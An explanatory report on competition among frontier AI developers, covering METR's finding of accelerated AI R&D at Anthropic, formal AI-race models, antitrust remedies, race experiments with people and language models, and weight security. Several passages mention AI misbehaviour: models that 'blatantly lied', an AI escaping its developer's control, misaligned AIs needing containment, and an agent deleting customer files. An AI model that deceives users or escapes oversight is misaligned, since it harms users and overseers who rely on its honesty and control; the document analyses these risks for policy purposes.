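| 15 | 36 | 24 | 12 |

With no help, B is 24 levels behind after 15 months and would need two more years to reach A's current level. With the same help, B is only 12 levels behind. That is still four times the original gap, so a customer comparing the two models would see A pulling away. But B reaches every level exactly three months after A did, as at the start.

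AI-assisted research widens the gap in ability between the leader and the follower even when both benefit equally. It lengthens the delay before the follower reaches the leader's current level only if the leader gets more out of AI than the follower will at that level, perhaps because the leader has more chips for experiments. The delay can even shrink if the leader sells its new model immediately and the follower uses it for research, because both then speed up at once. The follower stays three levels behind but can cover that distance in six weeks.

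Korinek and Vipra add the condition that further progress must not get harder too quickly. If AI doubles the speed of research but the next improvement takes twice as much work, improvements arrive no faster than before.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best public evidence on this mechanism comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including the test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff.

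METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3 or 3. The blogger thezvi quotes these findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI).

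METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, though it is quite unsure of that share. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

Measures of how much AI helps individual employees give much higher figures. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. Anthropic also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose coding is half of a researcher's work and becomes eight times faster. The whole job then takes

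0.5 + 0.5 / 8 ≈ 0.56

of the time it used to, which is a speed-up of only about 1.8. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used several standard economic models and estimated that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output. That result assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the estimate.

If Anthropic had doubled its pace while a rival stayed at the old one, Anthropic's lead would grow each year by 12 months of progress at the old pace. The lead would grow by about 4 months a year if Anthropic moved at 1.3 times the old pace, and by 24 months a year at three times.

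But METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with its rivals. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The difference could mean that Anthropic is accelerating more than the others, but METR says that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Google also took first place in the public rankings back from Anthropic during the same period, which suggests that rivals have also sped up or have found other ways to keep pace.

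METR's figures cover tasks that are easy to check, and progress may be slower on tasks that are harder to check. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. But METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, although it isn't confident of that.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing the causes was commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." Anthropic seems to believe that rivals could copy at least part of its speed-up. If so, its advantage depends partly on secrecy and could shrink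 if staff leave for rivals.

A lead could also grow for some time before outsiders noticed, because rankings of released models can miss an acceleration in development. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR added that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

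### If one project runs far ahead

Forethought's scenario of an AGI project that becomes a world government depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that it soon far surpasses human abilities. If people can align AI (make it reliably pursue the goals they give it), the project has to choose those goals. The simplest choice is to give its own governing board the final say. The project then uses its AGI to build superintelligence before anyone can catch up, and might automate most of the economy, disarm other militaries or stop rivals from building superintelligence. It could still choose to share power, for example by releasing its models, but the decision would be its own.

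For one developer to pull ahead, the intelligence explosion has to be fast, long-lasting and concentrated, meaning that the project can continue without much help from outsiders. Speed matters because it turns a short delay into a large gap in ability. If progress is twenty times faster than before, a rival three months behind is missing five years' worth of progress at the old pace. The rival may not be able to catch up if the leader can already stop it.

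Duration matters because a close rival could reach the same plateau if the intelligence explosion ran out of improvements after a month. Concentration seems to be the hardest condition to meet today because every frontier developer depends on chips from a few outside suppliers. Those suppliers, or the governments that control them, could withhold the chips the project needs.

Forethought considers a private company the least likely type of project to gain this much power, because its government starts out far stronger and can monitor it and take it over. A government project has no such authority above it, but other countries might threaten war or cut off chipmaking equipment to get access to the models. They would find this harder if the project belonged to a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain.

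METR's findings don't show that any of these conditions holds. A doubling of the pace is far short of a twentyfold increase, and people still do the most important parts of the research. But the scenario is hard to rule out because no bottleneck is known. Forethought itself says nobody yet knows how fast, sustained or concentrated an explosion would be.

### What competition authorities could do

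Merger review could help prevent one developer from pulling ahead by buying weaker rivals, but it has to cover more than formal takeovers. Microsoft, for example, hired most of Inflection's staff without buying the company. Korinek and Vipra want authorities to have stronger powers to block acquisitions in advance, because knowledge can't be taken back once the buyer has it.

Interoperability makes it easier for customers to switch developers. If developers used common standards for the programming interfaces (APIs) that connect customers' software to their models, a business could change models without rewriting its software. Korinek and Vipra also favor services that offer several developers' models for one flat fee, because separate subscriptions discourage people from trying more than one model.

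Access to computing is harder to guarantee. Governments can fund computing for universities, as the United States has begun to do, but this funding won't cover the cost of a frontier model. Courts could apply the essential facilities doctrine, which requires a monopolist to give competitors access to something they can't do without. Korinek and Vipra discuss applying it to AI models that have become platforms, and it might also apply to a cloud company that sells its own models. But three companies share most of the cloud market, so it would be hard to call any of them a monopolist.

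Limits on exclusive partnerships would help keep developers from depending on a single cloud company. Sharma would go further and have regulators make the large companies give up their stakes in developers, but developers could then lose a major source of money for frontier training.

To address the feedback from AI to AI research, Korinek and Vipra suggest that leading developers disclose more about how they build their models and give outsiders quick access to their best tools. In the earlier example, B's speed-up would then come at the same time as A's. These measures would also do what McCandlish wants to avoid. Korinek and Vipra accept that safety will have to take priority over competition if AI becomes seriously dangerous.

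People who want authorities to act early point to social media. Regulators did little to stop Facebook, now Meta, from buying young rivals, and years later a judge ruled that the company was not a monopoly. The Financial Times' *AI poses a new antitrust problem* cites the case as a sign of how hard it is to challenge an acquisition long after it is complete.

Others think early intervention could do more harm than good. An article from AEI, a free-market think tank, argues that regulators should not presume that large AI firms threaten innovation. Startups may work harder if they hope a big company will buy them, and investors put more money into fields where such purchases are common. Tech Policy Press also notes that a monopolization case looks ambitious when the technology is new, even though partnerships can give large firms an early view of a future rival's plans.

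The case for acting early is strongest where waiting would make the damage permanent. An authority can drop a bad interface standard or allow an exclusive contract it had banned, but it can't easily rebuild a developer after a larger company has absorbed its staff and technology. In a bust, several developers might come up for sale within weeks, and the obvious buyers would be the cloud companies that already own part of them. Ramzanali wants lawmakers to prepare their response before a crash. For competition authorities, that could include deciding which buyers they would accept for a failing developer, and whether its models and computing contracts should go to the same buyer.

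## Do more rivals make AI development more dangerous?

In most formal models of AI races, adding rivals increases the danger. The first rival adds the most, and economists disagree about whether a third or fourth makes things worse. The models' probabilities of catastrophe come from assumed inputs, and the race experiments published in 2026 don't isolate the effect of adding a competitor. Customers who want reliable products and rivals who look for each other's mistakes may make developers more careful, but there is little evidence of how much.

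### An early race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of an AI race that later researchers still respond to. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions don't affect the outcome because the race ends when one team wins.

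When μ is large, teams differ so much in skill that cutting corners rarely changes who wins. The model also includes enmity, *e*, which ranges from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster).

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and its AI is now less safe in those cases, which costs ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

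*s* = μ / (*en*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Each extra team lowers *s*, because a team that rarely wins has little to lose from making its own AI less safe.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for an enmity of 0.5:

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
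|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Adding teams lowers the risk in only one of these cases, where skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows. With μ = 1, the average lead is a third of a point for two teams and a sixth of a point for five, so having more teams leaves the leader less room for precautions.

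Frontier developers are probably closest to this public case, since anyone can look up how their released models rank. If so, the race model gives no reason to think that extra rivals are harmless. But it assumes a race that ends with a single winner, which fits a race to the first superintelligence better than a market where three developers keep overtaking one another.

### Splitting the same resources

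In the Armstrong model, precautions slow development but don't cost money. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide a limited budget between speed and safety. They find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, AGI arrives sooner, and the risk that it ends in catastrophe is higher.

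An invented example, much simpler than their model, illustrates the intuition. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed, and the probability that its AI is safe equals the share of its budget spent on safety. Each firm wants only to win with a safe AI. If one of *n* equal firms spends 1% more on speed, its chance of winning rises by about (1 − 1/*n*)%, which is 0.5% with two firms and 0.75% with four. The loss of safety is the same in both cases, so firms in the larger group spend a larger share of their budgets on speed. That share is (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1). If the firms' budgets total $12 billion, they spend $4 billion on speed when there are two firms, $4.8 billion when there are three and $5.1 billion when there are four.

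Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which a firm can expect to lose, rather than gain, from achieving AGI. Firms still race above that size because, as Dziuda explains in a summary from the university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose that winning is worth 100 to a firm and a catastrophe costs it 400. Three rivals will race whatever it does. The chance of catastrophe is 30% if the firm stays out and 32% if it joins, and joining gives it a one-in-four chance of the prize if the world survives:

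- Staying out: −0.30 × 400 = **−120**
- Joining: −0.32 × 400 + 0.68 × 0.25 × 100 = **−111**

The firm joins, although it would much prefer that nobody raced at all.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the threat of a terrible catastrophe wouldn't stop everyone from deploying AI. If the firm's decision didn't affect the 30% risk, the expected loss from catastrophe would be the same whatever the firm chose, so it would cancel out, however large it was. Tan calls the conditions under which developers deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it the "suicide region". This region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because developers behave as before while the expected outcome worsens.

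The cancellation depends on how much each developer thinks it adds to the risk. In the example, the firm adds two percentage points. If it stood to lose 1,000 in a catastrophe instead of 400, staying out would be worth −300 and joining −303, so it would stay out. Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan attributes the difference to when the players choose, which is before the race begins in that model and during the race in Tan's.

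The critical market size also affects what a limit on computing power would do. More resources per firm always speed up AGI, but according to UChicago Harris they can improve safety when there are few firms, because each has enough for safety research alongside capability work. Rationing chips could therefore make a small market more dangerous.

### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much a month of delay must reduce the risk before a developer will accept it. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses 5% of its computing for safety research, chooses what share to use for making its models more capable, and serves customers with the rest. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all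 of them.

Delay has two opposite effects on the danger. Safety research continues in the meantime, so developers know more when they reach each new level of capability. But they also spend more months with dangerous models in use. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as a cumulative hazard, *H*, which corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−*H*). A developer accepts another month of delay only if a month's delay by the whole industry would cut *H* by at least

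*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)Π / (Π + *NB*).

The symbols mean:

- *N*: the number of developers
- *r*: the monthly discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later (0.25%)
- Π: the prize of commercial leadership, which goes to one developer
- *B*: what each developer is worth without the prize (Gan sets Π at 3*B*)
- κ: how much an early arrival helps (at 0.075, each month of head start improves a developer's odds against a rival by about 8%)

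If three developers are level and one speeds up to arrive a month earlier, its chance of winning the prize rises by about 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.67 percentage points. The prize is worth 3*B*, so this is a gain of 0.05*B*. The developer's expected value is *B* plus a one-in-three chance of 3*B*, or 2*B*, so the gain is 2.5% of what it has at stake. Earlier payment adds another 0.25%, for a total of 2.75%.

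The developer compares this with the danger it adds. It causes only a third of the industry's hazard, so delaying by a month reduces the hazard by only a third as much as if all three developers did so. It therefore delays only if the reduction from everyone delaying is at least 3 × 2.75% = 8.25%. A catastrophe would also destroy the other two developers, but the developer ignores their losses. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

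The same calculation for other numbers of developers gives:

| Developers | *Nr* | κ(*N* − 1)Π / (Π + *NB*) | Required cut in hazard per month | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50% | 7.5% × 1 × 3/5 = 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 7.5% × 2 × 3/6 = 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
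| 4 | 1.00% | 7.5% × 3 × 3/7 = 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

With three developers, *H* is about 1.39. If they all delayed another month, *H* would fall by about 0.083, lowering the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. That reduction is just too small to make any of them slow down.

Under a common rule that set the same research share for everyone, the required cut would be only *r*, or 0.25%. Someone would still win the prize, so the industry as a whole would lose only time. The takeoff would last 69 months, with a 6% probability of catastrophe. The required cut is also 0.25% for a single developer, because the second part of the formula is zero when *N* = 1. So the risk rises from 6% with one developer to 53% with two, 75% with three and 81% with four. The last increase is small partly because four developers already spend as much on capability research as the model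 permits.

These probabilities rest on assumed values and are not forecasts. The 75%, the 18-month takeoff and the three companies all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that three racing developers would spend half their computing on capability research, and chose κ to produce that share. The three-developer row is therefore mostly an input, and only the other rows follow from the model.

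Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% risk for three developers. The required cut falls to 1.7% a month, and a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. If the risk is below about 12%, no value of κ makes the developers race at the assumed speed. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5–10%, though those figures don't assume a fast takeoff.

It is also hard to say how much of the danger comes from the prize, because its effect is multiplied when developers ignore harm to their rivals. A developer that counts a third of the harm acts as if every gain from speed were three times as large. In the 75% case, removing the contest for the prize would eliminate 91% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule. If developers already counted the harm to their rivals, removing the contest would eliminate only 39% of the original difference.

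### When each developer slows but the total risk rises

The table assumes that total hazard depends on how fast developers go, not on how many there are. Under this assumption, four developers pose the same total danger as three going at the same speed, and each causes a quarter of it instead of a third. This isolates the change in incentives but leaves out the worry that a fourth developer is one more place where something can go wrong.

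In another version of the model, Gan fixes the hazard that each developer causes at a given speed, so a newcomer adds its own hazard to the total. It also makes each developer less likely to win the prize. The required cut in hazard is 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three and 8.0% for four, so each of the four goes a little slower than each of the three. But even if each of the four caused 10% less hazard than each of the three, the total would be 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 units instead of 3. In Gan's calculations for one to five developers, total risk rises with every addition.

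Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a more hopeful result about extra rivals. In the paper's model, a catastrophe happens if the least restrained developer crosses an unknown threshold. Being more careful than that developer doesn't make anyone safer, so the others loosen their restrictions to match. The shared level of restriction depends only on the developer that most wants to win.

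In this model, two is the worst number of developers, provided that even the one most eager to win values winning less than it fears a catastrophe. With more developers, each has a smaller chance of winning and improves that chance less by loosening its restrictions. The risk it adds by loosening them doesn't shrink in the same way, because a developer that goes further than the others causes all of the extra risk itself. In Gan's main version, by contrast, each developer's share gets smaller as the number of developers grows.

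The better model depends on the danger. If all developers use similar methods and the danger is that those methods become uncontrollable beyond some level of capability, the most reckless developer matters most. If the danger is theft of a model or a mistake in training, every additional developer adds its own risk. Even in Polborn's model, a newcomer that would risk almost anything to win makes the other developers more reckless too, which could easily outweigh the benefit of a larger field.

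### Would publishing everything end the race?

In Gan's model, the race disappears if every developer publishes its capability research immediately and in full. They all then work from the same knowledge and arrive together, so extra research can't put anyone ahead. The hazard externality disappears too. With three developers, one developer's extra research brings everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as if all three had increased their effort, and it adds a third as much hazard. Because the benefit and the harm are reduced in the same proportion, each developer makes the same trade-off as the whole industry would.

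Real releases differ from those in Gan's model. A developer that publishes three months late keeps a three-month head start, which at κ = 0.075 improves its odds against a rival by about 25%. It can also keep its best research private. An open-weight release, for example, needn't reveal how the developer trained the model. Published research also reaches foreign developers, which Gan omits.

Gan also assumes that pooling the work of three developers moves the frontier no faster than one of them could move it alone at the same effort. But developers that stop duplicating each other's experiments might well progress faster. Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's report because the evidence could help others speed up. Partial openness could therefore narrow the gap between rivals and speed them up, while still leaving them something to race for.

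### When two rivals hold back

In Gan's model, developers choose one speed at the start and keep it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can adjust their speed at any moment and react to each other. Safety measures improve at a fixed rate, which is slower than a firm's top development speed. The firms face no danger until the more advanced one gets ahead of what the safety measures can handle. After that, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

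The two firms may race forever, or they may pace themselves. If they pace themselves, a firm that is behind hurries to catch up, while the leader goes a limited distance past the safe level and then pauses. If the firms are tied somewhat past the safe level, both pause until the safe level catches up, then advance only as fast as it rises.

Suppose profits grow by 4% a month when both firms race, and safety improves at half the firms' maximum speed. If both firms slow to that speed, their profits grow by only 2% a month. Both are still better off slowing down if racing carries a disaster risk of more than 2% a month. But either firm may still race, because it can take profits from its rival by getting ahead.

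Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. In between, either can happen, so a firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster progress on safety and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain, but even very fast progress on safety doesn't rule out a race.

This result conflicts with Tan's view that greater danger doesn't deter anyone. The firms here can pause and start again, and a leader that pauses directly reduces the risk to itself. Tan's developers decide only once when to deploy, and whoever comes second gets almost nothing.

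Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its newest models for six months, it can build a six-month lead before its rival reacts. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, knowing more about rivals usually made the race worse. Teams in that model choose their precautions once, so they can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. When firms can keep responding to each other, they can also use it to detect a rival's sprint and respond. The current market seems closer to this repeated interaction, but Fudenberg and Koh studied only two firms, and their results may not carry over to three or more.

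### Releasing too soon, or waiting for someone else

Competition can also affect when developers release a finished model. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) considers two firms, each with a new AI system that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its system immediately or test it privately first. A release reveals whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. The firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market, perhaps because it learns from its users or they find it hard to switch later.

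If private testing is accurate, releasing early teaches the firms little, and together they would earn more by waiting. Each may still release early to avoid losing customers. In some cases a firm would wait if it were sure its rival would too, but it releases early because it fears missing out.

When testing is poor, competition can instead lead to too few early releases, judged by the firms' joint profits. If two firms' systems are very similar, one firm's release reveals whether the other's system is safe as well, so each firm has a reason to let its rival go first and take the blame for any harm. As the probability that the systems are unsafe rises, firms go from releasing too early to releasing too little, until neither would release early even without competition.

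Making firms pay for harm would help, but Choi and colleagues don't recommend making them pay for all of it, because a firm receives only part of the benefit of its product. Suppose a system would earn its maker $100 million and give customers another $300 million in benefits, while a failure would cause $1 billion in harm. The maker gets a quarter of the total benefit, so it should pay for a quarter of the harm, or $250 million. If it had to pay more, it might hold back a product that was worth releasing.

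This corrects the balance between firms and society but does not address the pressure firms put on each other. To reduce that pressure, Choi and colleagues suggest shrinking the advantage of going first, making AI systems less alike, or regulating risky releases directly. Their model assumes that a withdrawn system does no further harm, so it fits a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice better than an AI that escapes its developer's control.

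### Experiments with people and language models

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned the player 1.4 units more that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onward.

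The player in front at the end won 100 units but might suffer a setback and lose everything, including the earlier payments. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. In the 60% version, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. People chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 60% as with 90%, and their appetite for risk, measured in a separate test, didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. For a player who was level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as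 high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). Both patterns also come from exploratory analyses and need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

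Every race in the experiment had exactly two players, so the results can't show whether having a rival makes people less careful, or whether adding a second rival would. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the formal models mostly concern harm to everyone.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average but didn't respond to its rival's last move as people did.

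They also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the models:

| Model | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% | 87.0% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as the group grew. But changing the number of players also changed the payments and the length of the instructions, so Pham and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a test of group size.

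Models also may not always understand the game. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Instructions also affected the choices. Across seven models, telling a model to play as a very risk-tolerant executive instead of a very cautious one raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. These results might matter for a company that lets AI agents make competitive decisions, but they are weak evidence of how the people who run AI developers behave.

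### Competition on safety

In most of these models, safety only slows a developer down. A commenter in the online discussion *ai arms race* objected to this assumption in the Armstrong model, arguing that teams need some safety for their AI to be useful in the real world. For example, a coding agent that deletes its customer's files has little value, even if its developer finished it quickly.

The Armstrong model can be changed slightly so that customers prefer safer products, and this preference restores half of the score a team loses by taking precautions. With five teams that don't know their own or each other's capabilities, μ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, this change doubles each team's safety level from 0.4 to 0.8 and cuts the probability of disaster from 60% to 20%. If demand restored all of the lost score, every team would choose complete safety, no matter how many rivals it had.

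Customers mostly reward safety they can see. Suppose a model makes an ordinary mistake once in 100 tasks and a disastrous one once in 10 million. A business that gives it 1,000 tasks will see about ten ordinary mistakes and can switch to a more reliable model, but it has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of seeing a disastrous one. If the model handles a billion tasks a day for all its customers, however, it will make about 100 disastrous mistakes daily. Customers also have little reason to pay for protection against harm that would fall mainly on other people.

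Having more developers could reduce the danger, because rivals are better able to find rare faults and can win customers by exposing them. If each rival has a 30% chance of finding a particular fault, the chance that at least one of three finds it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The benefit is smaller if they all run the same tests.

A developer that finds a fault in a competitor's model may have the same fault in its own. Publicizing the fault would then hurt both, so the developer might prefer to fix its own model quietly. Choi and colleagues' point about similar systems applies here, since the more alike the models are, the less one developer gains from exposing another's faults.

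*Who's Driving? (2025)* makes a more ambitious theoretical claim, that network effects in safety investment can reverse the usual race. A network effect makes something more valuable as more people use it. For example, a common method for testing models may be worth more to each developer if its rivals also use it, because customers can then compare the results. Developers would then have a reason to follow each other toward safety, rather than toward risk as the players in the experiment did.

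Competition on safety probably does most to improve products already on sale, because customers and rivals can't examine a model while its developer is still training it. But in Gan's model, half of the danger at full speed comes from training stronger models.

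## Would one frontier project be safer than several?

A single Western project would probably be no safer overall than several well-regulated ones, though nobody has strong evidence either way. It would end most racing between Western developers and leave thieves fewer places to steal model weights from. But it could push China to move faster, and the people who ran it would have AI that nobody else in the West could match.

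US officials have shown some interest in a single frontier project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said in early 2026 that it might be better if AGI were a government project, but that nationalization didn't seem very likely, SoylentNews reports. So far the government has kept the companies separate. In a White House accord later in 2026, each developer agreed to host outside evaluators in its labs, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026).

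The most detailed comparison is a rough research note from Forethought, which Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson published in December 2024 and updated in March 2025. They define centralizing as merging all existing AGI projects, or shutting down all but the leader, so that only one organization does pre-training. They use "Western" mostly to mean American, because they expected no serious AGI developers outside the United States and China.

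### Racing between Western developers

One project would have no Western rival to race, but Hadshar and Davidson think the gain might be small, because the government could restrain several companies at once without merging them. Gan's model supports this argument. In the model, a common rule on research speed reduces the danger as much as having only one developer does.

The government would have to write and enforce such a rule. Hadshar and Davidson consider this feasible, but they list the possibility that regulation could fail among the main ways they could be wrong. A government that can't regulate several companies well might not run a single project well either, so doubts about regulation are only a weak reason to merge the companies' projects.

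They also hoped that competition on safety would offset some of the racing. A commenter on Forethought's note replied that there had been little sign of this over the previous year, and that companies had shared hardly any safety research that mattered for their products. The commenter later added that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many customers used them anyway because they were more capable. A co-author of the note agreed that this was a small reason for pessimism and had also become more worried about racing, but still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

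### Racing with China

The longer the US lead, the more time US developers have to slow down when AI becomes dangerous. One project could pool the West's AI chips, reach that point sooner and have longer to pause before China caught up, which could reduce racing later.

China could undo this by pooling its own chips in response. Suppose US developers would reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months and Chinese developers in 30, a lead of 6 months. If pooling chips cut the US time to 18 months, the lead would grow to 12 months. But if pooling also cut China's time to 22 months, the lead would be only 4 months, shorter than with no merger.

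Hadshar and Davidson say the US project might not speed up, because of bureaucracy, the loss of competing ideas, or Chinese retaliation such as a blockade of Taiwan. Politicians who had created the project to beat China might also refuse to pause it, however far ahead it was. Hadshar and Davidson call the overall effect unclear, but their best guess is that racing with China would intensify. A project whose main purpose was safety might alarm China less, but Hadshar thinks the US is much less likely to merge its developers for that reason.

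Some commenters on Forethought's note thought a slower project would be an advantage because safety researchers would have more time. One argued that in nuclear fusion, a single reactor design took most of the government funding for half a century and held back the alternatives. Another answered that fusion probably had to wait for better magnets and electronics. Even if a merger slowed the United States down, safety researchers would gain little time if China kept going and was only a few months behind.

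### Protecting model weights

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, uses a five-level scale from the research organization RAND to discuss the security of frontier projects in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. A developer at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and levels 4 and 5 protect against hostile states. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, no AI company had reached level 3.

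The top levels can require security clearances, limits on foreign travel, windowless offices and a ban on personal devices. Belfield doubts that companies would accept these measures, which would drive away staff and slow their work, unless the government required their competitors to do the same.

A single project needs only one such system. A commenter on Forethought's note gave an example in which an attacker has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from one project. If there were three projects, the attacker would have to divide its effort and might have a 33% chance against each. The chance of at least one theft would then be

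1 − 0.67³ ≈ 0.70.

To match the single project, each of the three would have to cut its own risk to about 21%. The formula overstates the danger if the projects share weaknesses, because the attacks would tend to succeed or fail together.

Hadshar replied that several projects only have to be secure enough, not as secure as one. If each had a 1% risk, the total for three would be about 3%, which might be acceptable. Hadshar expected that the US government could bring two to five projects up to level 4, and perhaps level 5.

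A merged project could be harder to defend. If a national effort replaced three companies of 100 people with one organization of 1,000, spies would have more people to recruit. The merger would also show China how much the United States valued AGI, which might prompt earlier and heavier attacks. Hadshar and Davidson think merging would probably make theft harder for most attackers, and so help keep dangerous AI from spreading. They are less sure it would keep the weights from China, which is more skilled and more motivated than most attackers.

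### Fewer chances for disaster

The commenter also made an argument for merging that applies even if developers don't race. Each project that builds AGI risks building a misaligned AI. If that risk is 5% per project and independent across projects, the chance that at least one AI is misaligned is about 10% with two projects and 26% with six. Developers that use similar methods would tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers these totals but doesn't remove the problem.

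This argument assumes that attack is easier than defense, so that one misaligned AI can do more harm than several aligned ones can prevent. One co-author of Forethought's note disagreed, giving the example of five developers, two of which know how to align their AI. If all five continue, there will be three misaligned AIs, but also two aligned ones that may be able to contain them. If the government picks one of the five at random to continue, there is a 40% chance that the only powerful AI will be aligned and a 60% chance that it will be misaligned, with no aligned AI to contain it.

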